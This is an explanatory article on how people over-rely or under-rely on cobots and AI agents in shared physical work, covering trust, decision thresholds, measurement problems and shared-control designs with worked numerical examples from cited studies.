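# Human agency, over-reliance and under-reliance in physical work shared with robots and AI agents

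## What is reliance on a robot, and when is it too much or too little?

Reliance on a robot means leaving an action, or part of one, to the machine. How much a person leaves to it matters most when the two handle the same object, because a mistake can then break something or hurt someone within a second. For example, when a fitter and a robot arm carry a wall panel across a workshop, one at each end, the arm bears most of the weight and steers towards the frame where the panel will go. The fitter feels the arm's pull through the panel and can go along with it, push against it or stop it. If the fitter follows the arm towards a pillar that its camera has missed, the panel breaks. If the fitter fights the arm along a good route, they do the arm's work as well as their own.

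Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found both over-reliance and under-reliance in cockpits and control rooms long before robots began working outside safety fences. Robotics researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary. They have also borrowed measures from experiments in which people accept or reject a computer's advice on a screen, but these measures are less suited to physical work with a robot, such as moving a panel.

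### Cobots, agents and ways of working together

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot built to share a space with a person, without a fence between them. The term covers both robots that replay a recorded path and robots that plan their own. An AI agent is a system that chooses its own actions towards a goal. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies with human participants, describes such agents as perceiving their surroundings, reasoning and acting, either as pure software or in a body. In physical work, the relevant agents are those that act in the task or directly guide it, such as a cobot that plans its own route with the panel or software that guides a worker through a manual assembly step by step.

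A person and a robot in the same workshop may coexist, cooperate or collaborate. In coexistence, a robot arm drills brackets at one bench while a fitter hangs panels at another, and the fitter relies on the robot only to keep clear of people. In cooperation, the two divide the work towards a common goal. In collaboration, each partner's next action depends on the other's. Bütepage and Kragic (2017), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, illustrate the difference between cooperation and collaboration with two cooks. The cooks are cooperating when they make the sauce and the vegetables separately, and they start to collaborate when one notices what the other needs and cuts onions for both. The lowest level on the paper's own scale is instruction, where the human makes the decisions and the robot follows.

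Carrying a heavy object together is a standard example of joint action in psychology. Doing it with a robot is called physical human-robot collaboration. *Computational Model of Robot Trust in Human Co-worker for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines this as contact or a continuous exchange of force between person and robot in pursuit of a shared goal. Studies with "collaboration" in the title may not examine collaboration, though. Bütepage and Kragic found that most studies of physical interaction up to 2017 had assumed instruction or cooperation, with a leader and a follower.

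In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person and a machine both shape the same movement at the same time. Many such systems blend their commands using an arbitration weight, α, which is the robot's share of the executed command and ranges from 0 (the person alone) to 1 (the robot alone).

### Trust is not reliance, and feeling in control is not control

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. They place it in a sequence that runs from belief to behaviour. The fitter's belief that the arm has set down forty panels without a scratch contributes to trust, which contributes to an intention to let the arm lead. The fitter then acts on that intention unless something prevents it. For example, operators sometimes have no time to engage automation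 that they trust, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An exhausted fitter may also let the arm lead without trusting it much.

Robotics papers also use "trust" in another sense. In Wang and colleagues' 2022 model, trust is a weighted average of the person's recent performance, which the robot's software calculates as a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't measure what the person feels or what they leave to the robot.

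Human agency also differs from the sense of agency. Human agency is a person's real capacity to set goals, act on them and change the outcome. The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling an action, which psychologists sometimes estimate from how close together in time an action and its effect seem (intentional binding). Suppose the arm's software ignores every push below a certain force, and the arm happens to take the route the fitter had in mind. The fitter may feel fully in control of the movement, even though no ordinary push of theirs could have changed it. Another fitter may feel they have no control over the arm, even though they are holding a working stop button. A person can rely heavily on a robot and keep their agency, as long as they chose to rely on it and can take over the action in time to make a difference.

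### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

The terms for too much and too little reliance on automation go back to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley published *Humans and Automation*. They defined use as an operator voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, much of which they attributed to false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work with the result, and it can lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation.

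Lee and See give cases of both over-reliance and under-reliance. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Robotics researchers have kept two of Parasuraman and Riley's four terms, "misuse" and "disuse", which Wang and colleagues equate with over-reliance and under-reliance. "Over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are safer terms because "misuse" in current AI policy usually means deliberate harm, and the operators Parasuraman and Riley described intended none.

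Over-reliance and under-reliance can be measured only against a stated right amount of reliance. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, took this standard from rational choice. A rational person relies on an aid when doing so brings the largest gain or the smallest loss. Not relying on the aid in that situation is disuse, and relying on it when one would do better alone is misuse.

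Lee and See asked how well people's trust in automation matches its capability. They call trust above the system's capability overtrust, trust below it distrust, and a match between the two calibration. They also distinguish resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, from specificity, which is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. In a workshop, for example, a robot arm might succeed on nearly every straight carry but only half of its turns through a doorway. A fitter who rates it "pretty good" at both may be right about its average performance but overestimate it at doorways. Calibrated reliance therefore has to rise and fall with the robot's ability at the current action.

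### How good must the robot be?

The standard of gains and losses turns into a simple rule. Count the value of doing the action oneself as zero. If the robot takes the action and succeeds, the person gains G by comparison, and if it fails, the person loses L. With p as the robot's chance of success, leaving the action to it is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

on average. That is above zero when

p > L / (G + L).

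In an invented example, letting the arm place a panel saves the fitter one minute (G = 1), and a badly placed panel takes four minutes longer than doing the job by hand (L = 4). The threshold success rate is 4/5, or 0.8. An arm that succeeds nine times in ten saves half a minute per panel on average, and one that succeeds seven times in ten loses half a minute. If a failure lost 99 times as much as a success saves, the arm would have to succeed more than 99 times in 100 to be worth using.

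The person's own skill is hidden inside G and L. Let V be the value of a well-placed panel, C the cost of a botched one, h the fitter's own chance of success and e the effort of doing the job. Doing it oneself is then worth hV − (1 − h)C − e. If a botched panel costs the same whoever botches it, comparing the robot's two outcomes with that figure gives L = h(V + C) − e and G + L = V + C, and the threshold becomes

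h − e / (V + C).

If relying on the robot saves no effort, the person should do so exactly when the robot is better at the action. If it does save effort, the robot can be somewhat less reliable than the person and still be the right choice. If a fitter succeeds nine times in ten and values the effort saved at half a minute, and V + C is five minutes, the fitter should rely on the robot when its chance of success is above 0.9 − 0.5/5 = 0.8, the threshold in the invented case. A less skilled colleague using the same arm has a lower threshold, so relying on it can be over-reliance for the fitter but sensible for the colleague. Dzindolet and colleagues similarly argue that an aid's reliability is meaningful only when compared with a standard of performance.

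In *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), Sheridan and Parasuraman developed a fuller version for failure detection. Their criterion takes into account the human's and the machine's rates of misses and false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. A cobot's emergency stop needs this kind of analysis because failing to stop for a hand is much worse than stopping for a shadow.

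Besides doing the job or handing it over completely, the fitter can let the arm lead and watch it. Suppose that a watchful fitter catches eight errors in ten early enough to cut the loss from 4 minutes to 1. With an arm that fails once in ten actions, watching saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.24 minutes per panel. If the attention this takes is worth less than that, a fitter who looks away is over-relying, even though letting the arm lead was the right decision. Much of the over-reliance in physical work is a failure to keep checking an action that the person was right to hand over.

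### Right or wrong, left alone or stopped

An intervention is a person stopping, correcting or replacing a robot action. Setting interventions against the robot's correctness gives four outcomes.

| | Person leaves the action to the robot | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right | Reliance that served the person | Under-reliance |
| Robot wrong | Over-reliance | Needed correction |

This example uses 100 robot actions, 90 of them right, and four imaginary fitters. In the last column, G is still 1 and L is still 4, and each intervention is treated as the fitter doing the action, which is worth zero.

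| Fitter | Right, left alone | Wrong, left alone | Right, stopped | Wrong, stopped | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Always intervenes | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Intervenes on one action in ten, at random | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 45 |
| Intervenes on the robot's errors only | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The fitter who never intervenes accepts all the robot's good actions but catches none of its errors, while the one who always intervenes catches every error but loses 90 good actions. If a study reported only one row of the two-by-two table, one of these fitters would appear faultless. The last two fitters both intervene at exactly the robot's error rate, yet one gains twice as much as the other. How often someone relies on the robot is therefore a separate quantity from whether they rely on it in the right places.

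*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates how often a person relies on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI just as often, but always on the cases where the AI's advantage over the human is greatest. If the person does worse than this ideal, the loss comes from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Any remaining gap between the ideal and the best possible policy comes from relying on the AI too often or too seldom.

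Real data can show the same imbalance. In the RAVEN task of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a screen-based experiment, people who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its mistakes. People who saw the AI's predicted probability instead agreed less (75.8%) and recovered more (37.5%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of support, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this contrast, which the paper reports only descriptively. Low recovery does not necessarily mean that people trusted the AI blindly. Participants working alone got only 24.6% right, so many may have doubted the AI without having a better answer.

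### Why one bad outcome proves little

The name of the lower left cell of the two-by-two table is harsh because it can apply to a correct decision. If a fitter leaves ten actions in a row to an arm that is right 90% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is about 65%. Leaving all ten to the arm is still correct if the threshold for relying on it is 0.8 and the fitter has no warning of which action will fail.

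Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) traces the confusion to two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted a recommendation that turned out right or rejected one that turned out wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person deferred when the AI's expected performance was better than their own. Fok and Weld object to grading by outcome because it makes the grade depend on luck.

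The two gradings can count different events as over-reliance. Suppose the arm hesitates visibly before 10 of its 100 actions, and 6 of those 10 fail, as do 4 of the other 90. The arm's chance of success is only 0.4 after a hesitation, well below the threshold, and about 0.96 otherwise. A fitter who never intervenes has over-relied ten times under either grading. Grading by outcome counts the ten failures, while grading by strategy counts the ten hesitations, including the four that ended well, and leaves out the four failures that came without warning. A fitter who stepped in at every hesitation would have gained 70 minutes instead of 50.

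Over-reliance therefore means leaving to the robot what the person should have checked, corrected or done, given what they could have known. Under-reliance means overriding, duplicating or avoiding robot actions that would have served the person's own goals better. Both definitions follow the strategic reading, so applying them requires knowing how likely the robot is to succeed at each kind of action. An experimenter can set that probability in a laboratory, but an accident investigator usually has to reconstruct it from a single failure.

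### What researchers measure

No instrument reads reliance off directly. Studies of physical work use several stand-ins, often together.

| Measure | What it picks up | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Trust, perceived effort, comfort | They record attitudes, usually after the event |
| Intervention rate | Stops, corrections and takeovers | The count leaves out whether each one was needed |
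| Share of force | How much the person contributes, moment by moment | A light hand may mean reliance, agreement or tiredness |
| Gaze | Where the person looks, and for how long | People look without noticing, and notice by touch without looking |
| Physiology (heart, skin, brain activity) | Arousal, strain, mental workload | The same signal can come from fear, exertion or concentration |

Questionnaires are cheap and common, but their weak point is that researchers have to infer behaviour from attitudes. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale of people's tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect from the scale's name.

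Rating scales also have problems. Wang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Robot Trust and Self-Confidence Role Arbitration Method for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, lists response bias, differences in how individuals use a scale, and the difficulty of choosing how many points it should have. In Wang's experiments with a cobot, asking people which of two conditions was worse on a given criterion gave more precise and stable results than asking for ratings. However, these comparisons still measure people's impressions rather than their behaviour.

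The force a person applies measures reliance more directly. In experiments published in 2022, Wang and colleagues placed a sensor between an industrial robot arm and its handlebar to measure the person's push in every direction. Only one person took part, so the work demonstrates a way of measuring but shows little about people in general. In their model, the greatest force a person can exert falls as the muscles tire, so reliance and fatigue can produce the same sensor reading. Wang later reported force together with tracking error (how far the tool strays from the intended path) and failure rate, which makes the force readings easier to interpret. Light force suggests that reliance is working if the tool stays on its path, but that nobody is correcting the robot if the error grows.

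### Why a moving panel breaks the usual measures

Most formal measures of appropriate reliance come from experiments with advice, and they assume that the person decides, the AI advises, and the person then decides again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. A person who was right can keep their answer against wrong advice (correct self-reliance) or give it up (over-reliance). A person who was wrong can switch to correct advice (correct AI reliance) or keep their wrong answer (incorrect self-reliance). This scheme excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already thought the same.

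*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures reliance on an AI with four rates. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The other two rates are how often people adopt correct advice after a wrong first decision, and how often they keep a correct first decision when the advice is wrong.

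*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that without a measure of what people do unaided, nobody can separate reliance from a result that would have occurred anyway. In an early experiment that shows the problem, Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides, each shown for three-quarters of a second. The students saw the verdict of an imperfect computer aid before they answered. Their probability of error was .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right, and the researchers read the first figure as misuse and the second as disuse. But some of those students would have missed the soldier without the aid. In a companion experiment, the students answered before they saw the aid's verdict, and afterwards chose whether their own decisions or the aid's should count towards a reward. Even among those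 who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Much the same aid produced apparent over-reliance when people answered slide by slide and under-reliance when they made one choice about a whole series.

When a fitter and a robot arm move a panel together, the fitter makes no separate first decision that could be recorded. They feel the arm's pull from the moment both lift, and their intended route immediately starts to shift towards the arm's or away from it. It is also harder to judge whether the arm is right, because it may move in the right direction at the wrong speed, or pass a pillar on the left when either side would do. Lee and See warned in 2004 that reliance is often a matter of degree, and that treating it as on or off was a simplification to keep the discussion manageable. In shared control, partial reliance is normal. Within ten seconds, a fitter can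 let the arm carry the weight and do most of the steering, then do all of the final alignment themselves.

The two-by-two table also ignores timing. A correction that starts half a second before the panel hits the pillar counts as an intervention, even though the panel still breaks. Each party's share of the force can mislead too, because forces can cancel. If the fitter pushes left with 20 newtons and the arm pushes right with 20, each supplies half the force and the panel doesn't move, yet a smooth joint carry can also be a 50% share. The arbitration weight α doesn't resolve this, because it is only how much control the software gives the robot, and the person may respond by easing off or pushing harder.

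Experimenters have partial remedies. They can record each participant doing the task alone first and use that as the baseline, although carrying a panel light enough for one person is a different task from carrying one that needs two. They can also script robot errors at known moments and measure how soon and how hard the person resists. This gives them a definite wrong action and a time to measure from, but it tests people on faults that the experimenter chose.

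## How do a person and a robot share control of one movement?

Engineers mostly choose among four designs for sharing a movement. The software can blend the person's command with the robot's. It can use a simulated spring to pull a held tool towards a set position. It can switch the two partners between leading and following. It can also give one partner control of the tool's position and the other control of its force. The designs differ in who prevails when the person and robot disagree, and this affects whether people rely too much or too little on the robot.

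### Blending two commands

Most work on blending concerns teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot arm through a joystick or another interface instead of holding it. At each moment the software has one command from the person and one from its own planner, and it sends the motors a weighted average:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command.

*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) showed that many older kinds of assistance fit this formula, from force fields around obstacles to arms that finish a grasp by themselves once they are close enough. Some papers, including *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), use α for the person's share, so a high α can mean more control for either the person or the robot, depending on the paper.

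Suppose the user pushes the joystick to the right, which gives the command (1, 0), and the robot's planner commands straight ahead, (0, 1). With α = 0.5, the output is (0.5, 0.5), and the arm moves in a direction 45 degrees from the user's command. With α = 0.75, the output is (0.25, 0.75), and the difference grows to about 72 degrees. This angle between the user's command and the arm's motion is called the disagreement angle. When the two commands are equal in size and at right angles, its tangent is α / (1 − α).

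The disagreement angle can be zero even when the arm moves much more slowly than the user asked. If the robot's command is the exact opposite of the user's, the arm moves in the user's direction for any α below 0.5, so the angle is zero, but at α = 0.4 the arm moves at only a fifth of the requested speed. At α = 0.5 it stops, and above 0.5 it moves in the robot's direction.

A large angle does not always mean that the robot is wrong, because a person's command can differ from what they intend if their hand slips or the joystick is too crude for the task. Song, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a dilemma in *Robot Trajectron V2*. If software filters out a contrary command as noise, it may take the user to the wrong goal, but if it follows every command, it does not help a user whose hand shakes. Some systems return control to the user when the disagreement passes a threshold, but a command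 above the threshold may still be unintended.

### Guessing the goal

The robot's half of the blend depends on a guess about what the person is reaching for. The crudest method picks the object nearest to the user's current input. A better one takes the path so far into account and asks how much of a detour it would be on the way to each object. In the simplest version that Dragan and Srinivasa give,

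P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost) × P(goal),

where the extra cost is the cost of reaching the goal by way of the path so far, minus the cost of the best path from the start. If the detour costs 0.2 units for a bottle and 2 units for a box, and both were equally likely beforehand, the bottle now has a probability of about 86%.

The software then uses its confidence in the guess to set α. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated confidence as 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero, so confidence grows as the object gets closer. They compared two modes. In the timid mode, α rose with confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over completely once confidence passed a threshold.

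Eight students used both modes to grasp one of two objects, always the farther one. The researchers told the software the right goal in half of the tasks and let it pick the nearer object in the other half, where its guess stayed wrong until the user's arm came close to the farther one. Tasks with a wrong guess took 30.1 seconds longer. The aggressive mode was faster for every user when the task was hard and the guess was right, and clearly slower when the guess was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that this mode would save time overall only if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. By the threshold rule for relying on a robot, p > L / (G + L), this means that a wrong takeover lost about five times as much time as a right one saved. The figure is rough because there were only eight users, and it applies to this interface and these tasks.

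In aggressive mode, some users followed the arm's motion without realising they were no longer in control, because the motion matched what they intended. Users also moved less precisely in this mode, which made their goals harder to predict. Heavy assistance can therefore weaken the evidence it depends on. Dragan and Srinivasa's later article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in the user as well as in itself. Designers can also let the user choose α.

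### When two objects stand close together

When the guess was wrong, the students in the 2012 study moved against the arm, which lowered the software's confidence and gave them back control. This was easier than it often is because the interface tracked the user's own body, so reaching towards the other object eventually made that object the nearest. With a joystick, the software works out the user's input from the robot arm's current position, so it treats the robot's own movement towards the wrong object as evidence that the user wants that object.

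A cup stands 10 cm to the left of a glue bottle. The user wants the cup, but the arm is now directly in front of the bottle and 10 cm from it. The software treats the nearest object as the goal and sets α = 1 − d/40, with d in centimetres, so α is 0.75. The user pushes the joystick hard to the left while the robot's command points straight ahead, which again gives a disagreement angle of about 72 degrees. The arm drifts left as it approaches the bottle, but α rises to 0.875 at 5 cm, and the robot's command starts to pull the arm back to the right. If the user keeps pushing left all the way, the arm still reaches the bottle, moving less than 1 cm off its straight path.

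Pulling straight back doesn't stop the arm either. Three quarters of the command points forward and one quarter back, so the arm advances at half speed. If both commands have the same top speed, the user can't stop the arm's approach once α passes 0.5, which in this case happens 20 cm from the bottle. The only exception is if the arm drifts far enough sideways for the software to change its guess. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a user of a blended system can practically always find some command that gets a stationary arm moving again, but this is a much weaker guarantee than being able to reach the cup.

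A goal can get a high probability even when it fits the person's movement badly, because the probabilities only compare the goals on the software's list. If the path so far fits the bottle badly (an extra cost of 10) and the cup worse (15), the bottle still gets more than 99%. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* proposes basing α on how well the user's input fits the most likely goal, regardless of how the other goals fit, so that the robot assists less when no goal on the list explains what the person is doing. Confidence estimates are noisy, though, and Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) note in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* that finding a rule for α that is neither too timid nor too aggressive is generally hard.

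### Helping before the goal is clear

The software can also help without settling on one goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) treated the user's goal as unknown and had the robot choose the action with the lowest expected remaining penalty across all the goals the user might have. Solving this exactly takes too much computation, so they approximated it by calculating the penalty for reaching each goal as if that goal were known, then weighting the penalties by the goals' probabilities.

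From a point 40 cm away and midway between the cup and the bottle, both lie about 7 degrees from straight ahead, so moving straight ahead is good progress towards either. The robot can therefore help for most of the distance and leave the last few centimetres, where the choice matters, to the person.

With the 2015 study's system, users finished faster and with less input than with one that predicted a single goal and then blended their commands with its own. But their opinions were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and keeping control. A longer paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), explains that a system that waits for a confident prediction may not be able to help until the user has nearly reached the goal.

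A robot may not be able to identify a person's target until late in the movement. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants used a game controller to pick items from a crowded box while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen. The software took 2.6 seconds on average to identify the target with 90% certainty, and a whole pick took 4.4 seconds. A robot that waited for that certainty before helping would have given no help for more than half of the movement.

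Genua and colleagues set the robot's share of control using entropy, a measure of how widely the software's probabilities are spread over the possible goals. They divide the entropy by its maximum, so that 1 means all goals are equally likely and 0 means one is certain, then subtract the result from 1 to get the robot's share. With six possible goals, if the software gives one a probability of 90% and spreads the rest evenly, the robot's share is about 0.73. If it instead gives two neighbouring objects 50% each, the share is still about 0.61. The robot then draws the arm towards a point midway between the two, which helps while the arm is far from them but not at the end of the movement.

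People picked items in 4.4 seconds with the new system and 24.7 seconds with a distance-based system, which weighted its help by the distance to every object. The distance-based system sometimes pulled the arm towards objects nobody wanted, and participants often called it abrupt. They rated their feeling of control at 5.65 out of 7 with the new system and 3.10 with the distance-based one. A third system let people steer by themselves until they were near the goal and then finished the approach, but the experimenters had to tell it the goal beforehand. People took 11.2 seconds with it and rated their control at 5.80, which was not significantly different from their rating of the new system, although the robot's average share of the movement was only 0.23, compared with 0.68 in the new system. People can evidently give up a large share of a movement and still feel in control, at least when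 the software is usually right. The experimenters did not make the software guess wrongly on purpose, so the experiment does not show how easily people could have corrected it.

### Two safe commands can make an unsafe one

Blending has another weakness that better goal inference does not fix. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, pointed out that a weighted average of a safe human command and a safe robot command can be unsafe. Suppose a user steers a loaded arm to the right of a pillar while the robot's planner steers it to the left. Either route is safe, but an equal blend sends the arm into the pillar. Song and colleagues suggest generating several safe routes and blending the user's command only with the one that best matches it. Their work is on navigation, not arms, but the geometry is the same.

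Some newer systems give a person more control when they oppose the robot's movement. *BlenDAgger* (2026) is a method in which a person corrects a robot while it carries out movements it has learned. It compares the direction of the person's command with that of the robot's, and gives the person more control when the directions diverge, when the robot's uncertainty is high, or when the person pushes hard. It sets separate shares of control for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a person can correct the height without disturbing the rest. It also shifts control gradually so that people can react.

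Another approach lets the person change the robot's plan as well as its current movement. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts where the operator wants to go next and replans the path through that area. Once the new path suits the operator, they can let go of the controls. In a test with ten participants, operators spent 60.4% less time giving commands than under direct control, but only 10.1% less than with a simpler form of shared control. The paper also lists recent systems that use language models, some with camera images, to infer what a person is trying to do. These models can draw on common-sense knowledge, but many need the robot's situation described in words, and a person steering with a joystick doesn't express their intention that way.

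In a blended system, the rule that sets α determines whether the person or the robot has final control. A high α encourages over-reliance when the robot is usually right, since the arm goes to the correct place whether or not the person is paying attention. If the robot has been wrong a few times at a high α, people learn to push against the arm and may keep doing so when it is right. A very low α leaves them doing work the robot could have done. Software can also learn from experience when to assist, and a robot can move in a way that makes its goal obvious early, which gives the person more time to object.

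### Guiding the hand with a virtual spring

When a person holds the tool itself, the robot can guide them by force. The software calculates a target position for the tool and makes the motors pull towards it as if a spring connected the two:

force = stiffness × displacement.

Displacement is the distance between the tool and the target. Controllers usually add damping, which resists sudden movement. The target can stay still or move along a planned path, pulling the tool after it.

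The stiffness determines how far a push moves the tool. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg, moves it 10 cm off target when the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre, but only 1 cm when it is 5,000. If the robot's camera has missed a pillar and a fitter has to push a panel 20 cm off the robot's path to get around it, the fitter would need 100 newtons against the softer spring and 1,000 against the stiffer one. Almost no one could sustain a push of 1,000 newtons.

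*Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) used a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre to make a robot guide people's hands rigidly along its path. The target moved at 8.3 millimetres per second while the tool was working, so someone who tried to hold the tool still would have felt a pull of about 42 newtons after one second and 83 after two.

A tensed human arm behaves roughly like a spring too, and this links force guidance to blending. If the robot pulls towards one point with stiffness k_R and the person towards another with stiffness k_H, the tool comes to rest at a weighted average of the two points, and the robot's weight is

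k_R / (k_R + k_H).

If the robot's stiffness k_R is 1,500 and the person's stiffness k_H is 500, the robot's weight is 0.75. If the person tenses their muscles and triples their stiffness, the robot's weight falls to 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise treat the stiffness of such a guide as a form of α. But someone holding the tool can change the balance with their muscles, without waiting for software to revise its guess, and they feel a disagreement in their hand as soon as it begins.

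A person can overpower a soft spring, but a very stiff one leaves the robot in control of the movement unless somebody presses a stop button. Stiff guidance probably encourages over-reliance, because going along with it is easy and even an alert person can do little about an error they notice. With soft guidance, under-reliance is the more likely error. A person can override the robot at any time, and after pushing against a few bad paths, they may keep pushing when the path is good.

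### Switching leader and follower

In role switching, the person and the robot take turns leading. The robot's stiffness can determine who leads. The robot follows the person if it has no stiffness along the direction of movement, and moves the person along with it if its stiffness is high.

Vianello, Ivaldi and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of role transitions and adaptation in human–cobot collaboration*, tested what happens when a robot's role changes without warning. Sixteen people aged 24 to 30 each held one end of a saw while a robot arm held the other. In one mode the person moved the saw and the robot only kept it steady, and in another the robot moved it. In the reciprocal mode each partner pulled in turn, as two people do with a long saw. Sensors on the person's shoulder measured muscle tension, and the robot became stiffer as the person relaxed. Each mode ran for about two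 minutes before the robot changed to another. Participants knew a change would come but had to work out when it happened and what the new mode was.

People needed 7 to 10 round trips of the saw for their movement to become steady after they became the leader, and 14 to 17 after they became the follower. These counts are approximate because they depend on when a statistical test stopped detecting a trend. Over the first five round trips after a change, people who had just taken over from a leading robot moved the saw a shorter distance than people who had just handed the lead to the robot. Vianello and colleagues think that participants had grown used to the robot's contribution and did not take over quickly enough when it stopped.

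In a sawing task, a slow takeover makes a few strokes short. If a robot stops steering a heavy panel while the fitter is still following, nobody steers it for a moment. Over-reliance in role switching is therefore most likely just after the robot gives up the lead. Under-reliance can occur after the opposite switch, when someone who has been leading keeps pushing although the robot has taken over. The participants found it hard to become followers, but this doesn't show that they did unnecessary work.

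Whoever is leading decides the movement until the next switch, so it matters who can trigger one. Vianello and colleagues describe a method by Khoramshahi and Billard in which the robot detects that a person is physically trying to guide it, becomes the follower, and takes the lead again only when the person stops correcting it. This lets the person overrule the robot without pressing a button, but the software has to distinguish a correction from a stumble. Blended systems have the same problem with noisy joystick commands.

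### Position for one, force for the other

The last design divides the movement by function. Polishing a metal surface, for example, involves positioning the tool and pressing it down. Fitts' list, a set of rules of thumb from a 1951 report on air traffic control, assigns judgement and adaptation to people, and steady force and precise repetition to machines. It implies that the person should position the tool and the robot should press it down.

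Mol and colleagues tested this with 26 participants, each of whom worked in all four arrangements. A robot arm held a rotary tool with handlebars over a horizontal screen showing three dark rectangles, which represented surface damage. Pressing the tool on a rectangle gradually removed it, faster with more force up to 40 newtons. Pressing where there was no damage, or none left, created new damage, which the researchers call overblending. When the robot did both jobs, the participant supervised. The researchers had programmed the robot to stray outside the damaged area at fixed points, and the participant had to press a button to prevent harm.

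| | Person does both | Person positions, robot presses | Robot positions, person presses | Robot does both, person supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 110.0 | 112.9 | 109.3 | 90.7 |
| Overblending (points) | 0 | 21 | 12,368 | 5,269 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 24 | 29 | 66 | 10 |
| Own autonomy (1 to 21) | 20.5 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Own engagement (1 to 21) | 18.5 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
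| Usefulness of the system (−2 to 2) | 0.18 | 1.04 | −0.01 | 0.66 |

The usefulness scores are averages and the other figures are medians. The mixed arrangement that follows Fitts' list did better than the other mixed arrangement on nearly every measure, though the two did not differ significantly in speed. With it, people caused less overblending, felt less frustrated and rated the system as more useful. They also rated it as more useful than working without the robot's help, probably because it saved them so much physical effort, even though it made them neither faster nor more accurate.

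People's median rating of their own autonomy fell by 2 points when the robot took over the pressing and by 14 when it took over the positioning. Mol and colleagues suggest that people feel they control the task when they decide where the tool goes, whereas pressing feels like adjusting its intensity. This is plausible, but the robot in their experiment positioned the tool at its own pace and with a stiff spring (5,000 newtons per metre). Some of the lost autonomy and the frustration may come from this rigid guidance, and a softer spring might have narrowed the gap between the two drops. The autonomy scale was also new and not yet fully validated, and 22 of the 26 participants were men.

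Mol and colleagues write that overblending was lowest when the supervised robot did both jobs, but the medians were far lower in the two arrangements where people did the positioning. Scores varied widely in those two arrangements, with a quarter of participants above 9,000 points in each, and the differences from the supervised robot were not statistically significant. The supervised robot's score also depended on errors the experimenters had planted and on how fast people pressed the button, so it is little evidence of how accurate a robot would be at the job.

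Dividing the work by function gives each partner final control over its own part, though not always equally. When the person positioned the tool, they could also end the pressing by lifting it, because the robot stopped applying force once the tool was 3 mm off the surface. When the robot positioned the tool, the person could press less but could not move it elsewhere. In the first arrangement, the person can rely too much on the robot to apply the right force. A person concentrating on where the tool goes may not notice that it is pressing too hard, and if they misplace it, the robot still presses at full strength. In the second, the person can see a positioning error but has no good way to correct it. Under-reliance is less of a risk in both arrangements, because a person can't easily duplicate a job that the controls have given to the robot.

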